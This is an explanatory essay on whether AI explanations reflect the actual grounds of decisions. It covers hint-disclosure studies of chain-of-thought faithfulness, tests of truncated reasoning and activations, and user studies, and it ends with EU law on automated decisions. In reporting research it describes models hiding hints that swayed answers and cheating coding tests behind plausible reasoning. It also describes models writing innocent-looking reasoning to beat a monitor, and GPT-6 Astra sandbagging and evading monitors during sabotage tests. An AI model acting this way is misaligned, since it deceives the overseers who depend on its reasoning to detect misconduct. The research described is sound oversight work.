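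A proof that certain inputs were enough for a decision does not show that they count in favour of it. Good grades and being male were enough to get Bob into college, but being male was not a reason to admit him. The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct. If a clerk typed an extra zero in a loan applicant's income, the proof can show that a high income guaranteed the loan even though the applicant's real income was low.

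Even a sound moral principle can produce an unsuitable reason. Lindner and Möllney use the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital. "I visited you because visiting is not bad" might be a sufficient reason under one of HERA's principles, but the friend would hope to hear that the visitor cared about him.

Designers can catch some bad reasons by comparing each proved reason with a written reason theory. If an input appears in the proof but no default rule treats it as relevant, they should ask why it affects the decision. For Bob, this comparison would flag his sex and his hometown.

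## Checking the reasons a language model gives

A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, with doubts and qualifications that a list of sufficient inputs leaves out. It may write them before deciding, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, when someone asks for an explanation.

Reasons that a language model writes after a decision can't have influenced it, so at best they describe it correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a memorised table of sums of about that size. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described adding the digits and carrying, and left out the table.

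A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it. The answer can therefore depend on the chain of thought, but it can also depend directly on the question, regardless of what the chain of thought contains.

### Inserting a hint

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to add something to the prompt that could sway its answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position.

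Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to exam questions and counted how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose a language model refuses 1,000 loan applications. The lender adds a note that the branch manager expects an approval and runs each one again, and the model now approves 200. Its reasoning mentions the note in 80 of these cases, so the disclosure rate is 80/200 = 40%. In the other 120, the model might write that the applicant has a steady job, and a reader could not tell that the note had mattered.

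This number misses several things:

- Some decisions may have changed by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If 20 of the 200 changes had nothing to do with the note, and the reasoning in those cases didn't mention it, the rate should be 80/180, or 44%. The lender can estimate this by repeating the applications without the note.
- The note may have brought some of the other 800 applications close to approval without changing the decision.
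- The rate doesn't show whether the other reasons in the text made any difference. The model may have disclosed the note and also cited savings that it ignored.
- The test covers only the influence that the lender inserted. The model might disclose every note from the manager and never disclose that it relies on applicants' surnames.

The rate also doesn't measure how often the model follows hints, which can matter more than how often it discloses them.

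### Twelve models and three ways of counting

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which are trained to reason at length before answering. Each received 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint together changed 10,276 answers to the suggested one. The sixth, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed only 186, and the main results exclude it.

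Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have been more lenient.

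Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate, but hints changed only 612 of its answers, so about 369 changes went undisclosed. Hints changed 1,308 of Qwen3.5-27B's answers, and it disclosed 68.3% of those changes, which left about 415 undisclosed. A lender who picked Qwen for its higher disclosure rate could end up with more decisions whose real basis was hidden.

A second paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied two other classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. One searched the reasoning for 38 patterns of words, such as a reference to what the professor had suggested, and found disclosure in 74.4% of cases. The other also sent every text without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The table compares this combined method with Claude Sonnet 4.

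| What the hint says | Answers changed | Disclosed, patterns and panel | Disclosed, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
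| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The classifiers disagree most about hints that a professor favours an answer. In 883 of those cases the combined method found disclosure and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice. Young explains that the patterns detect any mention of a hint, whereas Sonnet checks whether the reasoning depends on it. For example, the reasoning might contain a mention that a professor favours C, a promise to check independently, and then an argument for C. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the combined method and seventh by Sonnet's judgment, and OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

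The right standard depends on the reader. A mention of the hint is useful to an inspector, because she can rerun the case without the professor. A refused applicant needs to know what made the difference, and being told falsely that the hint was set aside would mislead her more than not being told about it. If 40 of the lender's 80 disclosures included that false claim, the disclosure rate by the stricter standard would be 20%.

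The models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, according to a rough keyword count. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though a short answer may simply omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer often won't learn about the hint.

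#### Asking the model directly

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models exam questions with misleading hints. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials. This rate is not comparable with those above because it includes trials where the hint didn't change the answer. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models notice the hints and choose not to report them.

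The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a model can find a hint by rereading the question after being asked about hints. It may also say yes because being asked suggests that there was one. In a related test, Mehta told the models beforehand to look for hints and report them. They reported every hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. A lender therefore can't solve the problem by adding "disclose all influences" to the instructions.

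### Changing a fact that the text called decisive

A stated reason also implies a prediction that people can check. If the therapy assistant writes that it called for help because the patient had left a farewell note, the designers can delete the note from the case and see whether the assistant still calls for help.

If the assistant calls even without the note, the reason it gave may still be genuine, because the patient may also have named a place, which could be enough by itself. The designers should then delete the place and keep the note, and finally delete both. If the assistant stops calling only when both are deleted, its explanation was true but incomplete. If it calls even with both deleted, neither fact was necessary, and the designers need to look for another cause.

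Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat checking a model's stated reasons as a test of whether its description of itself is consistent with its behaviour. A scoring function compares the description with the model's behaviour on several related inputs and gives, for instance, 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. A single response can't reveal an inconsistency, because each response may look reasonable on its own.

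Developers can use such scores to train the model's descriptions to fit its behaviour or its behaviour to fit its descriptions. Both raise consistency, but only the first makes the model better at explaining what it already does. If the therapy assistant wrongly cites the farewell note and the developers then train it to respond to farewell notes, its next explanation may be true, but the one it already gave the patient is still false.

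### Truncating or altering the reasoning

Researchers can also change the model's reasoning, rather than the case, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The step had little effect, perhaps because the model had also memorised the answer.

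A finer test measures confidence. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and compare the model's preference for the right answer over its strongest rival before and after:

loss = 100 × (*clean margin* − *corrupted margin*) / |*clean margin*|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50%, meaning the damaged reasoning made the model more confident in the right answer.

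They tried this on three fairly small models, with 100 problems for each of three tasks. On a set of logic problems, the average loss was 84.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.6% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For Gemma-2-9B it was −52.5%, which means its answers didn't rely on its stated reasoning. No one could have detected this from its accuracy, because it got 99% of the problems right.

The results for single steps are harder to interpret because the test also deletes the later steps. Gemma may have done better partly because it had less text to distract it. Ye and colleagues also find that steps in the last 15–30% of the reasoning have little effect or a harmful one. The earlier steps may already have settled the answer by then, which would make the last ones redundant but not false.

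More generally, Barez and colleagues warn that an edited passage may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model could change its answer because the text is strange. A similar doubt applies to the blurred images that some saliency methods use.

#### When asking for reasons changes the decision

Removing the reasoning can also change the kind of decision process the model uses. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak. Its main model, Qwen3-8B, can answer with or without reasoning.

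| Version of the model | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Retrained to decide directly, without reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% |

The original model interrupted almost constantly when reasoning was turned off, but missed most good opportunities to interrupt when it was turned on. The retrained version made the best decisions overall but gave no reasons. If a clinic turned on reasoning to find out why its therapy assistant called for help, the assistant might therefore make different decisions.

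This complicates the truncation test. If the decision changes when researchers remove the reasoning, the cause may be the loss of its content or the absence of any reasoning at all. Mendi and Bent therefore also replace the reasoning with neutral filler. If the decision stays the same with the filler, the content probably didn't affect it.

### Comparing the text with activations

The tests so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) about *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that read the whole reasoning.

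A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. In one of Ye and colleagues' tasks, a probe recovered from Gemma's activations a quantity needed to solve the problem 82% of the time, even though Gemma got every problem wrong.

To test whether a model uses a concept to reach its answer, researchers have to intervene on that concept. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five models on four sets of questions, with and without reasoning. They used a second network to split the models' activations into features, which they treated as concepts, and found the concepts that were active in both runs. They then removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

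The two runs generally shared many concepts, but the amount of overlap barely predicted whether those concepts mattered. Cases with above-average overlap had a 54% chance of an above-average causal effect, compared with 50% for cases in general. Some concepts with a large effect never appeared in the written reasoning.

The researchers included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the hard questions that the model needs reasoning to answer, where the written reasoning is most likely to affect the answer.

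Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, turn a model's activations into a written description of how ideas emerge and move between its layers as it writes each piece of its reasoning. They also train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The description is easier to read than a list of activations, but its own faithfulness also needs testing.

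### Training for faithfulness

Developers can try to train models so that their answers have to pass through the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer, and set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** someone who reads *C* can predict *A*. In symbols, the uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
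- **Completeness:** once we know *C*, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about *A*, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing *C* changes *A*.

If the branch manager's note changes a decision but not the reasoning, the reasoning fails the second condition, because the note affected the answer without passing through it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for a right answer, and the training update can strengthen this direct shortcut from the prompt to the answer. Jia and colleagues keep the same reward but change the update. In one version, the part of the network that produces the answer can't use the prompt directly while the update is calculated. In another, the network runs normally, but the update can't strengthen the direct connection.

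Jia and colleagues tested these methods on models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. One task was to fix faulty code so that it passed a set of visible tests. A model can cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs while describing a genuine search for the bug in its reasoning. They report that their methods made such cheating more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, also made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

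Reasoning can meet all three conditions and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model invented arithmetic that ended in 4, and an analysis of the network showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint. A reader could predict the answer from this text, the prompt would add nothing to the prediction, and changing the arithmetic might well change the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why the model had written those steps.

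Rewarding the model for faithful reasoning has had mixed results. Mendi and Bent gave a correct decision a reward of 1, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. Once they allowed for variation between training runs, the resulting model was no better than one trained for accuracy alone. Rewarding reasoning that looks good is also risky. According to Barez and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that when the reward depended partly on a monitor's verdict on the reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving.

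### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a decline in *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect a model's behavior by reading its reasoning. The model's documentation describes a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed badly without being caught, and it could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks.

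These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, the results count against the hope that reasoning will become more revealing as models improve. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on reading their reasoning.

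### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They require that each step matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the reasoning, that the text include every important cause, and that the reasoning be sound. The last requirement seems out of place. If a model refuses a loan because of a fallacy and its chain of thought includes that fallacy, the explanation is faithful even though the reason is bad. They acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly, but still list soundness as a necessary condition.

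They worry partly about how people use these texts. They collected 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and had a language model classify what each claimed. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument relied on the text accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 out of 35 papers on medical AI.

Other researchers reply that a model's written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a monitor can stop it without knowing everything else that influenced the plan. Some tasks are also too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate steps, and for those tasks the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept both points and recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

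The disagreement is mostly about what the text is for. An incriminating sentence is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Reading the text can therefore help a monitor look for misconduct, even if the monitor misses many cases. The refused loan applicant is in a worse position because she needs the actual grounds for one decision, and the text may omit the ground she would want to challenge.

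In the table of hints, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that models disclosed unauthorised access more often than deference to a professor, which is somewhat encouraging for monitors, but the combined method gave the opposite result. Either way, a lender should probably worry more about deference, because it is much more common in ordinary work than stolen answers.

### What a formal derivation adds

A derivation from default rules avoids some of these problems if the program acts on its result.

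| Question | Formal derivation | Free-text reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision follow from the stated reasons? | Yes, and anyone can check each step | Not necessarily |
| Could something outside the record have changed the decision? | Only by changing the facts, rules or priorities, or by settling a choice that they leave open | Yes, directly |
| What would happen if a stated fact were false? | The program can recompute the result | Someone has to rerun the model, which may also react to the change in wording |

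The branch manager's note can affect a derivation only if a rule refers to it or it changes how the system establishes the facts. Reading a chain of thought can't provide that assurance.

A language model can provide this benefit if it writes formal reasons and another program uses them to decide, as in the systems that use an argument solver. Young describes Faithful CoT, an approach by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into computer code and running the code gives the answer, so the answer depends on the code by construction. However, this works only for problems that a model can put into symbols, and much open-ended reasoning is hard to express that way.

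Translation also loses information. Suppose the therapy assistant writes, "He says he is going to the usual place, which worries me more than a new one would, though he may only mean the café. His safety matters more than his wishes here." A translator might reduce this to the fact that harm is foreseeable and a priority of Harm over Wish, losing the comparison between places and the doubt about the café. The designers could keep the doubt by adding a rule that undercuts the threat if he means the café, but they would have to anticipate that kind of doubt.

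The translation also broadens the assistant's judgment, which was about this case, into a priority that will apply to every patient whose wishes conflict with preventing harm. Before storing a new priority, the system should therefore show a person both the original text and the formal version, and ask whether the word "here" matters.

If the model has already made the decision, a derivation translated from its text is only a post-hoc explanation. In the lender's 120 undisclosed cases, a translator could produce a perfect derivation of approval from the applicant's steady job, even though the manager's note changed the decision. The lender can prevent this by basing the decision on the derivation. It should also keep the note away from the model that extracts the facts, because the note could lead that model to describe a patchy work history as "steady".

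## Testing whether people can use and contest the explanation

Suppose the lender now bases each decision on a derivation and sends the applicant an accurate account of it. She might still misread the account, or understand it without seeing what she could dispute. To find out, researchers have to test what people can do with the explanations they are given. Few researchers do this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

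### Four tasks for the reader of an explanation

The examples in the table concern the robot childminder.

| Task | Example question | What the person has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The baby is crying and a pot is boiling over. Where will the robot go? | Which consideration prevails |
| Identify the goal | Is the robot trying to keep the children safe or to keep the flat quiet? | What the robot pursues over time |
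| Detect an error | The robot went to the kitchen. Did it get anything wrong? | Which facts and priorities the robot relied on |
| Change a decision | What would you correct to make it go to the baby? | What the decision depended on |

The last task comes closest to measuring *contestability*, which is whether someone can challenge a particular reason for a decision and have it revised. Jahn and colleagues claim that GRACE has this advantage but have not yet tested it.

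A test of error detection has to include correct decisions as well as incorrect ones. An explanation that merely made people suspicious would help them catch more mistakes, but it would also lead them to object to more correct decisions. Researchers also need a group that gets no explanation, because people can answer some questions with common sense alone.

Many studies instead ask people whether they found an explanation satisfying or whether they trust the system. But a satisfied reader may have misunderstood the explanation, and trust is only desirable if the system is trustworthy. It is more informative to check whether people rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

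### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent tried to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent had, a question that random guessing would answer correctly 25% of the time.

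Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, then rated their confidence, the ease of the task and their understanding from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
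| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People did better than chance for every goal only with the video. With the reward forecast, they identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but did little better than chance on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign alone. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. The parts of the screen that people expected to matter for each goal seem to have differed from the parts the networks used.

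The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The reward forecast came second in accuracy and last in all three ratings. People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although they were right far less often with the description. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about those descriptions, and about 28% of those were correct.

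Which explanation scores best depends partly on the task. If the task were to predict the agent's next action, a description of that action would get a perfect score because it contains the answer. The video shows the agent playing, so people could work out its goal by watching. Knowing the goal is useful for someone debugging an agent, but it doesn't explain why the agent turned left at a particular corner.

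The experiment also had no group that saw the game without an explanation. Some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing. Better instructions might have raised the scores but would not remove the main worry, that people who misread an explanation often felt sure of their reading.

### Predicting what a team of robots will do

Explanations are harder to write when several robots act together and each can see only what is nearby. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, simulate such a team many times and record the order in which it finishes tasks. The explanation uses "must" when the order of two tasks is clear and "may" when it is uncertain. For example, task A must be done before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and task B may also have to be done first.

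The researchers tested the method in two small studies, mostly with people in their twenties recruited through university mailing lists. They compared it with a single-agent method, which they adapted by explaining each robot separately and combining the results.

In the first study, 20 people read summaries of the team's plans and answered questions such as whether one task always came before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old ones. Although they learned their scores before rating the summaries, they rated the new ones higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

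In the second study, 21 people used explanations to predict what the robots would do. For some questions, they had to work out why the robots had failed a task on one map, then apply the answer to another map. People did better with the new explanations on every type of question, and this time they also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities. Ratings followed performance closely in this study but barely at all in the first, so researchers can't use ratings as a substitute for testing performance.

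The older method was a weak baseline because it was not designed for robots that cooperate. Both methods are also post-hoc descriptions of regularities in what the robots did, and a regularity such as "A comes before C" need not have been a consideration in any robot's decisions.

### Noticing that an agent has got worse

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people could detect a harmful policy change and act on it. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The system then offered a new policy that fitted the corrections better. Most participants could keep the old policy or accept the new one, which the researchers warned them might be worse.

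One group of participants compared the two policies on the same board they had just corrected. Another group compared them on a board chosen to maximize the difference between the policies' scores. When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, the first group made the right choice 42.0% of the time and the second group 72.7%. The second group also did slightly better when the new policy was an improvement, so the contrasting board had not simply made them suspicious.

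The groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 4.98 for the same board and 4.90 for the contrasting one. People who saw the same board agreed more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see the effect of their feedback. It did show them the effect on that board, but this was a poor guide to the effect on other boards.

At the end, participants could play for a cash bonus themselves or have the agent play for them. In the group that saw contrasting boards, but not in the other groups, people who chose the agent had better agents, on average, than people who chose to play themselves. This difference is better evidence of well-placed trust than a high trust rating would be.

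However, to find the contrasting board, the system had to know how many points each ball and each mistake was worth. Designers who know that much about what a user wants could just tell her which policy scores higher. In most real cases they don't know, so they would have to look for situations where the policies behave differently and let her judge.

### Explaining a robot by its rules

Researchers have also asked people about explanations based on an agent's own norms. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. The robot has a rule to leave the shop with everything the person wants, and a stronger rule not to leave with anything it hasn't paid for. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

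The program answers a "why" question in four steps:

1. Check that the question is right about what happened. If someone asks why the robot bought nothing, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. Look for another course of action that would have made the answer different. If there is none, reply that the alternative was impossible.
3. Count the violations of each rule in both courses of action. No amount of success on a weaker rule can make up for breaking a stronger one.
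4. Report whether the alternative would have been worse or just as good.

If someone asks why the robot didn't leave with both items, it answers that it could have, but that doing so would have broken more important rules. The person can then ask which rules, and why breaking them would have been worse. If someone asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says that buying the watch would have been just as good. These answers are faithful because the robot used the same rules and priorities to choose its actions.

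The researchers showed 89 people conversations with the robot. Some read the full answers, some read vague ones such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", and some read answers containing barely translated logical formulas. People who read the full answers agreed more strongly that they understood the robot's message and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot more to follow norms than people who read the formulas did. The difference in trust between the full and the vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

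All of this rests on people's reports of their own understanding, and such reports were unreliable in the Ms. Pacman experiment. The researchers could easily have tested people's understanding by asking what the robot would do if it had enough money for both items, or if the rule against stealing were the weaker one.

None of these four studies compares a reason-based explanation with a post-hoc explanation of the same decision, so they don't show which kind helps people more. Three compare ways of describing or demonstrating what trained agents do, and Kasenberg and colleagues compare a norm-based explanation with worse versions of it.

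A direct trial could use a loan program that decides by written rules. One group would read the program's derivations, a second would read explanations from a method such as LIME, which would treat the program as a black box, and a third would get no explanation. Because the same program would make every decision, any difference between the groups would come from the explanations. The researchers could plant mistakes in some of the facts and some of the priorities, then ask people what they would challenge. Derivations should help most with mistaken priorities, because LIME's coefficients don't show whether a reason was defeated or undercut. But people might do better with three coefficients than with a derivation of thirty rules.

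### When the person responsible disagrees with the system

Often a system only recommends, and a person, the *human in the loop*, decides. In their paper on responsibility, Baum and colleagues argue that this person needs to know the system's reasons. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, is filling a senior post. He thinks April, a Black woman, is one of the three best applicants because she has good grades from Yale, relevant experience and a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three.

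The argument starts from the common condition that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description. Herbert knows he would be rejecting April. If the system marked her down because of her race, he would also be discriminating against her, but he has no way to know that.

Herbert also can't tell whether he or the system is right. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. If he can't compare its reasons with his own, his decision is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he disagrees, unless his own reasons are conclusive.

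With the system's reasons, Herbert could find the source of the disagreement. It might be about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about what a fact counts for and how much. Baum and colleagues suppose that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as undercutting her degree, and also as a reason against her because it suggests a lack of integrity. From a counterfactual explanation, Herbert would correctly learn that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but not whether the bribe had undercut her degree, counted against her integrity, or both. He might accept that the degree no longer counts for much and still object that April's integrity is not in question, since her mother paid the bribe.

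This is a good argument for giving Herbert reasons, but it overstates how helpless he is without them. If he and the system make different mistakes, their agreement gives him more grounds for confidence. When they disagree, he can read April's file again and may find something he missed. Baum and colleagues accept that he could sometimes rely on track records, but note that these are hard to establish in hiring. However, none of these methods would reveal a hidden bias, the case in which April most needs someone to be responsible.

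They also want explanations to give the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, but they weaken their proposal by allowing a LIME-style copy of the system to supply it. Rudin's objection to copies applies here. Herbert might read in the copy's explanation that April is likely to leave soon, accept this as a fair point and drop his disagreement, when the original system had relied on her postcode.

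Giving Herbert accurate reasons may not be enough either. The people in the Ms. Pacman experiment were given explanations and still misjudged what the agents were doing. A company that wants him to bear responsibility should check that managers like him can use its explanations to find planted errors.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) argue that a system doesn't have to reveal what caused its decision. They draw on research in moral psychology suggesting that people often act on intuition and find reasons later. Society copes by asking whether the action and the reasons given meet moral and legal standards. If they do, society can ignore the original motive. They propose treating an opaque network's output as a kind of intuition and having a second component find reasons for it.

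That component might be a program that searches written legal and ethical rules for a justification and stops the system if an action breaks them. It might instead be another neural network trained to produce reasons. They argue that it matters less if this second network is also opaque, as long as its reasons consistently meet the standards. Retraining the first network with these reasons could also gradually bring the two networks into agreement. They present this as a research plan and report no experiments.

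The plan has two strengths. If the rules forbid hiring anyone without a licence, the program can block unlicensed applicants regardless of why the network chose them. A reason found after the decision can also be a good normative reason. If the program reports that April lacks a required certificate, Herbert should take that into account even if it played no part in the network's decision.

But he could easily give it too much weight. He might think he has two things to consider, the missing certificate and the output of an accurate system that took it into account. If the network really relied on April's postcode, he has only the missing certificate. He should assess a reason supplied afterwards on its merits, without giving it extra weight because the system is accurate.

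The plan fails most clearly when the rules permit several decisions. Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for a job, five of them women, and the system picks three to interview. The rules allow all 120 possible shortlists, ten of which contain only men. If the network is biased against women and picks one of those ten, the program can truthfully report that all three men are qualified. A fair lottery would also produce an all-male list one time in twelve, so nobody could identify the bias from a single list. The reasons given would still be true each time, even if the system picked only men every month.

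People consider motives in such cases. If Herbert rejected April because of her race, she would have a complaint against him even if he could later give a respectable reason. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception for a judge who has taken a bribe. The comparison with human practice therefore supports giving reasons afterwards only when nobody has cause to suspect the motive, or when the motive doesn't affect whether the decision was acceptable.

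The company could strengthen these reasons by making them binding, as in the reason model of precedent. If the program justifies rejecting April by her four years of experience, it would then have to reject others with four years or less, unless it can cite a relevant difference. This would make it harder for a biased network to keep producing excuses. The company should still rerun applications with only the sex or race changed, because consistent rules can leave a lot of room for choice.

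### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The company that made the assessment told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and gave her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

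The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

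The GDPR therefore requires a company to give the actual reasons for a decision and to explain them in a way people can understand. The court linked these requirements to the right to contest the decision, which people can't fully use if they don't understand the reasons for it. On this reading, a company can't satisfy the law with a respectable justification that played no part in the decision, and Benzmüller and Lomfeld's plan would sometimes produce such justifications. An explanation taken from a simpler copy of the model would also be risky. But the right is to learn what the company did with the data, so an accurate account of a bad reason could satisfy it.

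The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation can do this, but as the bribe example shows, it may not tell someone which objection to make.

Companies often say that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Someone who sees only part of the information will depend on the authority to confirm that the explanation is true.

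Herbert's decision about April might fall outside this right, because he makes it himself. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is closer to his situation. When an organisation makes certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, the article entitles the person affected to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed duties for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the amended timetable.

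As worded, Article 86 requires less than the Court of Justice did. An account of the system's role has to be true, so the company couldn't claim that Herbert had ignored a recommendation he followed. But the company might comply by telling April that the system ranked her outside the top three and that Herbert put most weight on experience. The article doesn't expressly require the company to give the system's grounds for the ranking, and April would need those to discover that it had used her race.

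A company can test whether an explanation is clear enough to use. It could plant a wrong income or an old debt in some draft notices, give the notices to people who don't work in lending, and count how many pick out the entry that would change the decision.
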